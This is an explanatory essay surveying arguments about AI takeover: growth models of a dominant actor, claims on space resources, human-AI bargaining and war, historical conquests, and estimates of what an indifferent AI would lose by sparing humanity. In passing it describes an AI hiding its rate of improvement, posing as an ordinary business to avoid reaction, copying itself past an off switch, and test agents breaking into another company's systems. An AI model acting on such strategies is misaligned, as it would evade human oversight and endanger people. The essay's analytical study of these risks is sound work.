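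Fast growth does not by itself let anyone pull ahead. Suppose A produces 60% of the world's output and B produces 40%. If both grow at the same rate, their shares never change. If A grows at a steady 6% a year and B at 4%, the ratio of A's output to B's after *t* years is

1.5 × e^(0.02*t*),

and A needs about 209 years to reach a 99% share.

The result is very different if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the equation

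*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting output and *k* is a constant. Under this equation, an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. The last column of the table sets *k* so that A and B again start at 6% and 4%.

| Years from the start | A's share, equal rates | A's share, steady 6% and 4% | A's share, growth speeds up with size |
|---|---|---|---|
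| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 60% | 62% | 63% |
| 10 | 60% | 65% | 69% |
| 15 | 60% | 67% | 86% |
| 16 | 60% | 67% | 93% |
| 16.5 | 60% | 68% | 98% |

A reaches 99% after 16 years and seven months, when its output is doubling every three weeks. A month later the equation gives A infinite output, so it must stop being accurate at some point. But world output only has to grow about 120-fold for A to reach 99%. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that solar panels on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could supply 100 times the energy people use now, so growth on this scale might be possible on Earth. With steady rates of 6% and 4%, world output would have to grow about 170,000-fold before A had 99%, and A would need energy from space long before then.

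The result also depends on A being self-contained. If countries trade, they grow as a bloc, and the larger bloc pulls ahead. Forethought concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter. If its share grew as Britain's did in the industrial revolution, it would reach about 70%.

Copying is a more serious obstacle, because followers can adopt in a few years what the leader took decades to invent. Forethought finds this objection fairly convincing and thinks a leader would need a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. A commenter in the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that spying and copying happen at human speed, so ideas would not leak 100 times faster if the leader were advancing at 100 times the normal pace. This reply works if people do the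 copying, but followers with capable AIs of their own could copy much faster.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated a leader and a follower thousands of times. Each run used random values from wide ranges for the unknown quantities, including how quickly technology spreads and how much income goes into new hardware. The leader had a head start of three months to two years. The two sides eventually drew level in 20% to 24% of runs. In 39% to 62% of runs, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's by year 20, or at least 99% of their combined income. The percentage depended on the length of the head start and how quickly investment adjusted.

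These percentages depend on the simulations' assumptions, so they are not probabilities. In 96% of the runs with a 100-fold gap, better AI directly sped up further improvement in AI. This effect occurs whenever one parameter is above zero. Sytsma drew that parameter uniformly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so five-eighths of all runs included the effect by assumption. The simulations also assume that people keep control of their AIs.

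These models are more informative about when to act. In Sytsma's simulations, the follower responded once the leader was five times richer, using measures such as tight controls on chips and supply chains. The strongest response prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only about 12% of the runs with it. Anyone relying on vigilance to stop a takeover would therefore have to act while the gap still looked small.

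An AI that broke away from its developers would start with much less than 60% of world output. Forethought considers a company that has a monopoly on the best AI and buys $1 trillion of machines and other physical capital, when the rest of the world has $400 trillion. Nine doublings would put the company ahead. That would take nine months if its capital doubled every month, or nine years if it doubled every year, the rate Forethought estimated for the period just after AI matches people. Forethought has since said that a burst of software progress could come first and make faster doubling more plausible. An AI that started with $1 billion of machines would need about 19 doublings. People might well fail to react in 19 months, but in 19 years they would have many chances to, unless the AI seemed to be an ordinary, law-abiding business.

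### The first claim on the solar system

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and nobody owns the rest. By capturing it, a country, company or AI could gain an overwhelming advantage without taking anything from anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to the growth of Russia, which used better military technology to expand its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900. The Russian state is still powerful largely because of that land, despite the upheavals since.

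Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output would get 60% of the solar system or nearly all of it. The answer depends heavily on how fast machines in space can multiply. If two sides' machines double every *d* years and one side starts *L* years earlier, the early starter is ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*).

A one-year lead means little in today's economy, but it could decide who gets almost everything if machines multiply fast enough. If the machines double every year, the early starter is twice as large as its rival and ends up with two-thirds of the material. If they double every month, it is 4,096 times as large and ends up with 99.98%.

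This assumes that nobody interferes. Rivals might attack the launch sites or the early machines, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think they would be more likely to do so if international law clearly banned exclusive claims. Rivals might not have long to act, because whoever is already in space has an advantage over anyone who still has to climb out of the Earth's gravity.

Even if growth on Earth made no one dominant, claiming resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. In Forethought's example, a country briefly produces 90% of world output because it has better technology. Other countries would catch up once technology reached its limits, but if the leader had already claimed 90% of the solar system, they would lack the resources to do so.

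### Whether latecomers could overtake a probe

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that nothing can travel faster than light, so a first mover could begin settling other stars before anyone could intercept its probes.

How much protection this gives depends on the distance. Leaving aside the expansion of space, a probe travelling at a fraction *v*₁ of light speed reaches a target *D* light years away after *D*/*v*₁ years. A faster probe, at *v*₂, still arrives first if it leaves no more than

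*D* × (1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂)

years later. For the nearest star, about 4.2 light years away, a probe at 99% of light speed is almost impossible to beat, because even light itself would have to leave within about 15 days. For a galaxy a billion light years away, a rival that travelled at almost the speed of light could leave 10 million years later and still win. Against a first mover whose probes travelled at 80% of light speed, a rival at 99% could wait 240 million years.

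A small head start therefore secures the nearby stars but not the distant galaxies. An AI that wanted the galaxies would have to launch very fast probes or stop its rivals from launching. If it already controlled the Sun, it could probably do both.

The same arithmetic encourages waste. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) warns that if anyone may keep whatever they can take and defend, rivals could use up resources pushing more and more probes closer to light speed. It leaves the size of the waste uncertain.

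A star may be easier to defend than to capture. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a defender could surround its star with dust, which would destroy almost anything arriving at close to light speed. They say they know of no standard study of the question. If they are right, whoever reaches a star first can keep it, and rescue from outside is unlikely. News of a conquest might take millions of years to reach the neighbouring galaxies, whose inhabitants would then have little reason to spend resources on a response.

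Forethought proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent guard that enforces a few basic rules wherever the probe lands. But people would first have to build a superintelligence they could trust completely, and Forethought says it would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees. The requirement would also have to take effect before the first probe leaves. Whether an indifferent AI could take the galaxies therefore depends mainly on whether it could gain control of Earth and the rest of the solar system.

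### Whether intelligence would bring that much power

Some people who fear a takeover do not expect an industrial explosion to come first. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's main forecast, that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". On this view, an AI would secretly invent something that let it bypass the human economy, so growth figures would give no warning. For this to happen, intelligence alone would have to produce enormous power very quickly.

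Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, doubts that a superintelligence would take over. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans huge power over nature. Davis answers that the much larger increase in brain size before humans evolved had no such effect. He also says that running faster only saves time, because a machine ten times slower could do the same things if its users waited. He thinks people could easily build an off switch into a robot where the robot could not reach it.

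MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that saving time is the danger. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour, or 2,700 years in a day. MIRI accepts that such an AI might have to wait for slow physical work, such as building a particle accelerator, and that people could watch it more easily while it waited. The off switch works on a robot, but a program that has copied itself onto other people's computers has no single switch.

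Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that people who expect an intelligence explosion have given too little evidence for such an extraordinary claim. Good ideas tend to get harder to find, one slow step can hold up all the others, and exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in what computers can do.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that ideas get harder to find, citing an estimate that the world's research effort rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. They calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort, or perhaps 10,000 times if experiments and equipment caused delays. But they cautiously project a 10-million-fold increase in the decade after AI matches human researchers. If that is even roughly right, diminishing returns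 alone would not prevent a decade of very fast progress. The projection assumes, however, that AI research effort will keep multiplying after AI matches human researchers, and Thorstad's doubts apply to that assumption too.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around it. They distinguish what an AI can do from the power people give it, and think people can limit that power with familiar methods such as monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs.

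Their history is a good guide to how fast companies will adopt AI, but it is less helpful for predicting an AI that acts without permission, as OpenAI's test agents did when they broke into another company's systems. Those agents got past some restrictions but gained nothing like the factories, mines and power plants needed to take over the solar system. An AI would have to get these from people, by trade, deception or force, and slow adoption would give people more time to notice.

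Several years of steady AI progress would count against a growth explosion already under way, but only weakly against a later one. If each advance is harder than the last, AI might be doing much of the work just to keep progress steady. In the growth equation, each gain makes the next one come faster, so progress is not steady, but early growth still looks almost ordinary. In the table, A gains only nine percentage points in the first decade, then 29 in the next six and a half years.

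### Compromise or war

An AI that could fight people might still prefer not to. *AGI & War* discusses an argument by the economist Garett Jones, who points out that powerful people and countries today usually trade with weaker ones instead of destroying them. Trade benefits both sides and war is expensive, so he sees little reason for an even more powerful agent to behave differently. *AGI & War* replies that killing people today would destroy most of what there is to gain, because they are the most valuable part of the economy, but that this would no longer be true if machines did the work.

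Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, examines the question with the bargaining model, a standard theory of why wars happen. Suppose people and an AI both want resources worth 100. The AI has a 70% chance of winning a war and taking everything, and fighting would cost each side 10. The AI can then expect 60 from war, and people can expect 20. Any deal that gives the AI between 60 and 80 leaves both sides better off than fighting. If *p* is the AI's chance of winning and *c* is its cost of fighting, the most people can hold out for is

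100 × (1 − *p*) + *c*,

which is 40 here.

Bargaining fails if the two sides disagree too much about who would win. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 90% and people put it at 50%, the AI will not accept less than 80 and people will not give up more than 60. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely because people find AI abilities hard to measure and the weapons would be new.

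A deal can also fail if one side is getting stronger. Suppose the AI would win half the time today but 95% of the time next year. People can expect 40 from fighting now. Next year the AI could get 85 by fighting, so it would not honour any deal that left people with more than 15. People therefore have a reason to attack at once. An AI that understands this has a reason to hide how fast it is improving, or to attack first. Goldstein suggests capping increases in AI abilities, partly to prevent this.

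A war between humans and AIs might be hard to limit even if both sides wanted to. Countries can agree to spare each other's cities and prisoners because both sides have them. AIs may have neither, so Goldstein proposes making the two sides more alike, for instance by giving AIs territory.

He limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power, because a vastly stronger AI would not need to bargain. In the formula, the share people can hold out for approaches zero as *p* approaches 1 and *c* approaches zero. Bargaining might keep the peace while the two sides were fairly evenly matched, but an AI that expected to become much stronger could obey the law, save its money and wait.

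Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more hopeful about what happens when people are weak. In his basic model, an indifferent AI needs zinc that people own. It buys the zinc if people can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. The worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor move to a rival AI's territory, and the AI ignores the future. Like the rest of his model, this holds only while the AI needs what people produce.

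A population of AIs might still keep the peace out of self-interest. If AIs robbed people, weaker or older AIs would have reason to fear being robbed next, so all of the AIs might prefer secure property rights. Forethought describes a similar problem for coalitions in its work on outgrowing the world. If 51 of 100 equal partners can abandon the other 49 and outgrow them, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this may decide not to abandon the first 49.

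Forethought thinks a shared ideology or binding promises could overcome that fear. Copies of one AI with the same goal would have even less to fear from one another, and would count as a single AI in step 5. AIs with different goals would be more likely to compete, which could give people allies or leave them caught in a war. But they could instead respect one another's property and divide everyone else's among themselves.

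### What past conquests show

European governments did much the same during the Scramble for Africa in the late 19th century, when they negotiated borders among themselves and paid little attention to the people who lived there. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, uses this as one of many historical parallels to a takeover by a superintelligence. The Scramble shows that rivalry between strong powers does not necessarily protect weak ones.

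The Norman conquest of England shows how a small force can take over a large society. A few thousand Norman and allied soldiers won the Battle of Hastings in 1066, and their leaders then rebuilt landholding, the law and the church around themselves. Whoever held these central institutions could rule through them without defeating every village. Pizarro did something similar in Peru with a few hundred Spaniards by capturing the Inca emperor. Better weapons and organisation only partly explain the Spanish conquests. Pizarro arrived during a civil war, after disease had weakened the population, and Cortés had many local allies against the Aztecs.

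These cases make it harder to dismiss a takeover on the grounds that an AI would start out small. They are weak evidence of how likely a takeover is, because *Precedents for the Unprecedented* collects conquests that succeeded. Other attempts failed, as when Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, in the middle of the Scramble for Africa, and kept its independence. A fair estimate would have to count such failures, and historians remember fewer of them.

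History is also a poor guide to how long an AI's control would last. Most African countries regained their independence within about a century, and other countries caught up with Britain after copying its industrial methods. Conquered peoples outlived their conquerors and learned from them, and empires grew weaker or changed their aims. An AI that kept its goals and controlled nearly all production might never give people a similar chance to recover.

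Most of these conquerors also needed the people they conquered. The Normans needed English peasants to farm the land, and colonial governments in Africa wanted labour as well as territory. Millions of people died in some of these conquests, but the rulers usually had a practical reason to keep the rest alive. An indifferent AI with its own robots would not need human labour, so it would not have that reason.

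## Cost estimates of leaving humanity a share

Step 6 of the argument is that an AI in control of the solar system would leave humanity little or nothing. People often object that space is far too large for this to happen. Nearly all of the Sun's light misses the Earth, so an AI could leave people alone and still collect almost all of it.

### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

Yudkowsky wrote the essay on MIRI's website to answer this objection. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius *r* at a distance *d*, and it catches a share of the light equal to

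π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (6.4 × 10^6)² / [4 × (1.5 × 10^11)²] ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10.

An AI that enclosed the Sun in collectors would lose at least that fraction of the Sun's energy by leaving a gap for Earth. For the French businessman Bernard Arnault, whose wealth Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, the same fraction is $77. Arnault could easily send you $77, but he won't because he doesn't want to. Even if he spent his money at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about two billion purchases, and there are far more than two billion things he could spend it on.

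The essay also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, where one commenter pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. As a share of his wealth, that is more than a million times the fraction of sunlight that Earth needs. Others replied that he gave to causes he had chosen, not to strangers who wanted $77. Another commenter suggested a different analogy, in which Arnault takes over a founder's company that earns $77 a year and makes it enormously profitable. The founder asks to keep receiving the $77 so as not to starve. Most human owners would probably agree, but they would do so out of sympathy or a sense of fairness, which an indifferent AI lacks.

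Yudkowsky claims only to have refuted the argument that people would be safe because the solar system is so large. He adds that if an AI did care about people, the size would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so keeping everyone alive would take 800 gigawatts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

The $77 is a minimum, because the Earth moves. A fixed gap would have to be a band following Earth's whole orbit. The band would be as wide as the Earth looks from the Sun, about 0.005 degrees, and would take up about 4 × 10^-5 of the sphere. This would be enough only if the Sun were a point. The Sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth, and light reaches us from every part of its face, so a gap at Mercury's distance would have to be much wider to let all of it through.

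| What the AI leaves | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Enough energy to run eight billion human bodies | 2 × 10^-15 | Less than a tenth of a cent |
| Only the light that would hit Earth | 4.5 × 10^-10 | $77 |
| A gap at Mercury's distance that follows the Earth | 1.3 × 10^-5 | $2.3 million |
| A fixed band, treating the Sun as a point | 4 × 10^-5 | $7 million |
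| A fixed band at Mercury's distance, with the Sun at its real size | 0.7% | $1.2 billion |

An AI could avoid most of this waste by leaving no gap in its solar collectors and lighting the Earth with lamps. If a third of the sunlight it collected became usable power, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, the lamps would cost a few hundred dollars on Arnault's scale.

A swarm's waste heat would be another problem. As a commenter on the LessWrong copy noted, the swarm would give it off as infrared. If a swarm inside Earth's orbit radiated this heat evenly in all directions, the Earth would get nearly as much energy from the swarm as it now gets from the Sun. If the swarm also had a gap to let sunlight through, the Earth would get almost twice as much energy as it does now, making it roughly 50°C hotter. The AI would therefore have to direct its waste heat away from the Earth or shade the planet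 from it. By the same reasoning, the Earth might not freeze behind a complete swarm, contrary to what Soares expects. People would still die, because crops could not grow in the dark.

### Whether people could pay their way

People might hope to buy sunlight by working for the AI. The economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage seems to support this hope, because it shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with two invented countries.

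| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Hours to supply itself with 30 of each, without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Hours to supply itself with 30 of each, with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia trades 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. In the time each country takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania could make 1.5. Both countries gain at any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog, and here they trade at two.

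The comparative advantage argument compares trading with not trading, but not with conquest. Freedonia saves one hour of labour by trading with Sylvania. If it could save two by seizing Sylvania's land, even after counting the labour spent on the war, it would do better to seize it. Yudkowsky points out that the arithmetic depends on everyone's labour continuing to exist. When cars arrived, many horses' work was no longer worth the hay they ate, and their owners sent them to glue factories. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land was often worth more to the Europeans than the trade.

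An indifferent AI would keep a person alive only if their work was worth more to it than what it could produce with the resources that person needs. Crops turn roughly 1% of sunlight into food, so feeding one person takes about 10 kilowatts of sunlight. Solar collectors with one-third efficiency would turn the same light into more than 3 kilowatts of power. The person's work would therefore have to be worth more to the AI than anything its machines could do with that power. Human work might be worth that much while machines were scarce, but that would be surprising once the AI could build as many as it liked.

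Some commenters on the LessWrong copy thought Yudkowsky had ignored the better arguments for trade. One was that war usually costs more than a deal, as Garett Jones also argues. Another was that AIs will start out inside a system of law and property and, unlike horses, can sign contracts. One reply was that AIs might end up producing everything while people lived on investments and taxes, and the AIs would then only have to agree among themselves to stop paying. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, similarly argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word, because nobody could punish it for breaking a bargain. Contracts could protect people in the early years, while AIs still depended on human institutions, but not for the billions of years it takes to settle the galaxies.

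Thompson finds some hope even when the AI is too strong to punish and has no long-term interest in people. Adapting research on bandits in precolonial west central Africa, he argues that the AI does better to pay in advance for goods that don't exist yet, because people could respond to theft by producing only enough to live on. But people can't withhold land and sunlight this way.

### What an indifferent AI would gain

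One of the gains Soares mentions is the energy in living things. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he estimates from memory that burning everything alive on a square metre of ground would release about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on it. By that estimate, burning all life on Earth would release about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in ten days. The Sun emits that much in less than a thousandth of a second.

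That would be almost worthless to an AI with a finished Dyson swarm, but an AI still confined to Earth might use it to start expanding sooner. By Ord's figures, about three galaxies become unreachable each year, so starting ten days earlier would save about a twelfth of a galaxy on average. That is billions of stars, but only about five trillionths of everything the AI could reach. A completely indifferent AI would still take this small gain, though an AI with even a little concern for people might give it up.

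Soares also thinks it would be easier to kill people than to watch them for ever in case they built a rival superintelligence. Shulman replied that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with what keeps the person alive, and the guards could also look after people's homes. Christiano thought even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well under one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. These replies assume the AI has already won control. Christiano agrees that a weaker AI, still fighting for control, might find killing people the easiest way to win.

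### The price of a month's delay

Christiano first objected that Soares had not quantified what an AI would gain by killing people. He guessed that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, nearly all of it from building faster. An AI that built as fast as it could would ruin Earth's climate and kill people as a by-product, which Christiano considers both more plausible and more important than a Dyson swarm blocking the Sun. He thought keeping the planet habitable might delay the AI by about a month, or by only hours or days if growth were as sudden as MIRI's researchers expect.

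The rate at which galaxies slip out of reach, about one part in 5 billion a year, gives a way to check these figures.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 in 1.8 trillion | Less than a hundredth |
| One month | 1 in 60 billion | About a quarter |
| One year | 1 in 5 billion | 3 |
| Five years | 1 in 1 billion | 16 |

Christiano's range therefore covers delays from about two days to five years, and his guess of a month is well inside it. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt similarly estimates that the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of what it could eventually reach.

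Greenblatt also distinguishes keeping people alive from preserving the Earth as they know it. Preserving the planet would take the most resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry boiled the oceans would take fewer, and scanning their brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth of the resources available. An AI with very little concern for people might choose one of the options that takes fewer resources. Greenblatt counts scanning as death if the person would object to it on reflection.

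An AI might lose little more by leaving people the entire solar system. It could send a probe at 80% of light speed to the nearest star, 4.2 light years away, and build its first swarm there. If that star had suitable planets, the AI would start about five years late and lose about a billionth of the galaxies it could otherwise reach. But people with a whole star to themselves would be better placed to build a rival, so a cautious AI would still want guards.

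### Whether an AI would care slightly

By these estimates, leaving humanity a share would take so little that an AI with almost any concern for people might do it. Christiano considers this the crux of the issue and complained that Soares's post did not discuss it. If *c*, the fraction an AI would have to forgo, is one in 60 billion, the dispute is mostly about whether *w*, the fraction it would willingly forgo, is zero.

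Christiano points out that a trillionth of what humanity spends is about $100 a year. Human societies readily spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on respecting gods that most of the people involved doubt exist. Humans are the only highly intelligent beings anyone has observed, and they have some concern for weaker creatures even though nobody designed them to, whereas developers at least try to make AIs kind. He thinks training is messy enough to leave an AI with many small preferences, and he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that makes a complete lack of concern almost certain.

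Soares replies that there are many ways to care about weaker beings, and few of them would leave people alive and well. An AI might grant wishes so literally that only the most careful people would survive. It might also replace people with something it liked better, much as humans protecting a wilderness might redesign it to remove the suffering of wild animals. Soares does not count an improved replica of humanity as humanity. Christiano answers that normal kindness includes asking the people you are helping and trying something else if they hate it. That is true of kind people, but his answer assumes that an AI's concern would include respect for what people want, which Soares doubts.

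Current models offer Christiano some support, since the values they state are, if anything, more socially approved than those of most people. The experiments can't show whether a far more capable system, free to revise its own goals, would keep those values. A small preference about people might also be a cruel one. A commenter on the LessWrong copy asked why an AI that was one-trillionth kind could not also be one-trillionth fond of watching its enemies suffer. Christiano accepts that an AI might have preferences about people that conflict with their own, but he thinks it is unlikely to have no preferences about them at all.

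### Why slight care might fail

Redwood Research's notes describe several reasons an AI that cares slightly about people could still let them die. One is impatience. If an AI values results 1% less for each year of delay, waiting a month loses it about one part in 1,200 of the value, roughly 50 million times what it loses in galaxies. The discounting paperclip maximiser described earlier, which wanted the Sun but had no use for other galaxies, would therefore need to care about people far more before it spared them. Greenblatt notes that impatience also has a benefit, because an impatient AI has less reason to attempt a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal.

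Competition could make an AI lose even more by sparing people. Suppose two AIs start out the same size and their machines double every month. If one waits a month for people's sake, its rival becomes twice as large, and the AI that waited ends up with a third of the solar system instead of half. If both agree to wait, neither falls behind, so the loss depends heavily on whether AIs can make binding agreements. This is why Christiano worries more about war between AIs than about indifference, whereas Soares expects one AI to win too quickly for a long struggle over resources. If Soares is right, the winner would still give up little by sparing people, though he doubts it would give up even that.

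The AI might also never get round to it. People and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities unrelated to their main work, because even a small task takes somebody's attention. Every employee of a building firm might be willing to give a cent to save a rare beetle, and the firm could still pave over the beetle's habitat because nobody had the job of looking for beetles. Greenblatt considers such neglect possible but unlikely, partly because an AI running a vast industrial expansion might handle small side tasks better than people do. Allowing for all these problems, and for deaths during the takeover, he puts the chance of human extinction after a takeover by misaligned AIs at about one in four.

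A reader who replied to the notes imagined an AI that loses 1 point for every living person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses for its own purposes. This AI would kill everyone rather than delay its expansion by a month, although the reader supposed it would slow down to spare people. By killing eight billion people it would lose 8 billion points, as much as it gains from 8 million stars. By waiting a month it would lose about a quarter of a galaxy, which is at least 10 billion stars, or 10 trillion points. Even with the lowest estimate of the number of reachable stars, it would wait only about 20 minutes to spare everyone.

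Much depends, then, on how an AI's concern for people grows with its wealth. An AI that set aside a fixed fraction for people, as a charitable billionaire might, could easily spare them. An AI that weighed a fixed value per person against a fixed value per star would lose more from the same month's delay if more galaxies were within reach. The vastness of space, which was supposed to protect people, would therefore make this AI more dangerous to them.

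### Payment from elsewhere

An AI with no concern for people might still spare them if it expected someone else to reward it for doing so. It could meet aliens who wanted living humans, or who would trust it more for having treated its makers well. Some philosophers also discuss acausal trade, in which agents that can never communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict how the other reasons. A related idea is that an AI could not rule out being in a simulation run by someone who rewards AIs that spare their creators. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces this idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson and notes that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls it "anthropic capture".

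Sparing people would take so few resources that even a very small chance of a reward could be worth more to an AI than what it would lose by waiting. Soares doubts that the reward would ever be for sparing humans. Distant agents could use their resources for many other things, and a simulator might instead reward an AI for pursuing its own goals efficiently. He finds it plausible that an AI would sell humanity to aliens, but it would only need to store brain scans for that, and it could kill everyone once it had them. If the aliens revived people from the scans, humanity would have only the resources the aliens chose to give it.

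### Survival without the galaxies

Nearly all of these reasons for hope depend on an AI having to give up very little to spare people, which means people would get very little. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov forecasts on this basis that people will survive, possibly in great comfort, while AIs keep almost all of the roughly 4 billion galaxies he takes to be reachable.

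Nesov thinks life on that small share could be very good. Humans treat farm animals badly because they want something from them, but a superintelligence would need nothing from people and so would have no such reason to mistreat them. Once it had decided to keep them, running their part of the universe well would take only a fraction of the resources it had given them. But however skilled it was, it could not create more matter, so people could never grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge. In the very distant future, as stars burned out and matter perhaps decayed, a small share would run down to almost nothing.

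"Small" covers a very wide range here. A trillionth of the reachable stars is between a billion and 100 billion stars, the upper figure being about the number in the Milky Way. An AI that wanted people to have resources might give them that much, while one that wanted only to keep them alive could stop at a few shelters. A commenter on Nesov's post objected that the outcome he describes requires the AI's concern for people to fall within a narrow range, since slightly less would lead to extinction and slightly more would give them a real share of power.

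Nesov assumes that AIs will have at least this minimal concern, and he accepts that his forecast fails if they don't. He thinks humanity's best chance of a larger share is to act before AIs have an overwhelming advantage, or to delay building them. By Ord's figures, waiting 1,000 years would put only about 3,000 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies beyond reach, whereas humanity would lose nearly all of them if it were permanently disempowered. Waiting would mainly harm people alive today, who might die of old age before a superintelligence could help them.

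Soares and Christiano are closer on this than the tone of their exchange suggests. Soares accepts that his argument covers only an AI with no concern for humans at all, and that expecting everyone to die requires a separate argument that AIs will be that indifferent. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. In a related discussion, he said Christiano had moved him somewhat towards thinking an AI would keep people and warp them instead of killing them.

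Christiano concedes that an AI might kill people because it wanted resources and did not care about human life, though he thinks other causes are more likely. He thinks a takeover could well kill billions of people. He says the exact probability makes little difference to how much he worries, partly because he wants humanity to build a flourishing civilisation as well as survive. Neither of them suggests that an AI's slight concern for humans would leave humanity more than a tiny share of the galaxies.

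## What astronomers have and have not seen

If civilisations on other planets have built AIs like the one in the argument, some of those AIs may have started spreading through space billions of years ago. Astronomers should be able to see what those AIs have done to their galaxies, or the AIs should already be here. So far astronomers have found no sign of either.

### The Fermi question

The Fermi question, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is why nobody has found any aliens in a universe so old and with so many stars. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, as Armstrong and Sandberg note, so even if only one in a billion had produced an intelligent species, there would be hundreds. Most would have had a head start on humanity, since by one estimate three-quarters of the stars that could support complex life are older than the Sun. The galaxy is about 10 billion years old, and even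 slow ships could settle its disc in 50 million to a billion years.

The puzzle gets harder if probes can cross between galaxies, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's launch design. They ran their travel equations backwards to count the galaxies from which a probe could have reached us by now.

| Time of launch | At 50% of light speed | At 80% of light speed | At 99% of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years ago | 263,000 galaxies | 1 million | 1.9 million |
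| 2 billion years ago | 2.6 million | 9.6 million | 17 million |
| 5 billion years ago | 77 million | 245 million | 388 million |

The second row covers the 2.6 million galaxies within about 1.2 billion light years. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of launching an expansion at half the speed of light by two billion years ago, the chance that none did would be only about 8%. So if such journeys are possible, either the civilisations that make them are extremely rare or something prevents us from seeing them.

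### Swarms around nearby stars

A Dyson swarm absorbs starlight and gives off all of that energy as infrared waste heat, so a star with a partial swarm would look brighter in the infrared than other stars of its type.

Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos – II*, looked for this excess in about 5 million stars within 1,000 light years. They found seven candidates, all small red stars, and later added three more. In the original seven, 7% to 17% of the total light seemed to be infrared excess. Dust can cause such an excess, but usually around young stars, and these did not look young.

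Later checks have explained most of the candidates as chance alignments with distant galaxies. WISE, the infrared telescope used in the search, blurs together objects less than about 6 to 12 arcseconds apart, so a dusty galaxy behind a star can look like heat from the star itself. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G* (2025) reported a galaxy with an active black hole beside one candidate. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos – IV*, pointed the James Webb Space Telescope at two more and found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. A swarm at the temperature the data suggested would have been at least a hundred times closer to its star. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked the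 other candidates against older images and catalogues.

| Candidate | Likely source of the infrared light | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| D and E | Background galaxies | Webb images and spectra |
| G | Background galaxy | Detailed radio images |
| B and C | Almost certainly background galaxies | The infrared light is centred away from the star, on a faint second object |
| A | Probably a background galaxy | A radio source in line with the star |
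| F, H and J | Possibly background galaxies | Marginal signs in older data |
| I | Unknown | No clear sign of a second object |

The older data showed no clear sign of a second object at candidate I or candidate D, but Webb found one at D. Candidate I is therefore less promising than it looks.

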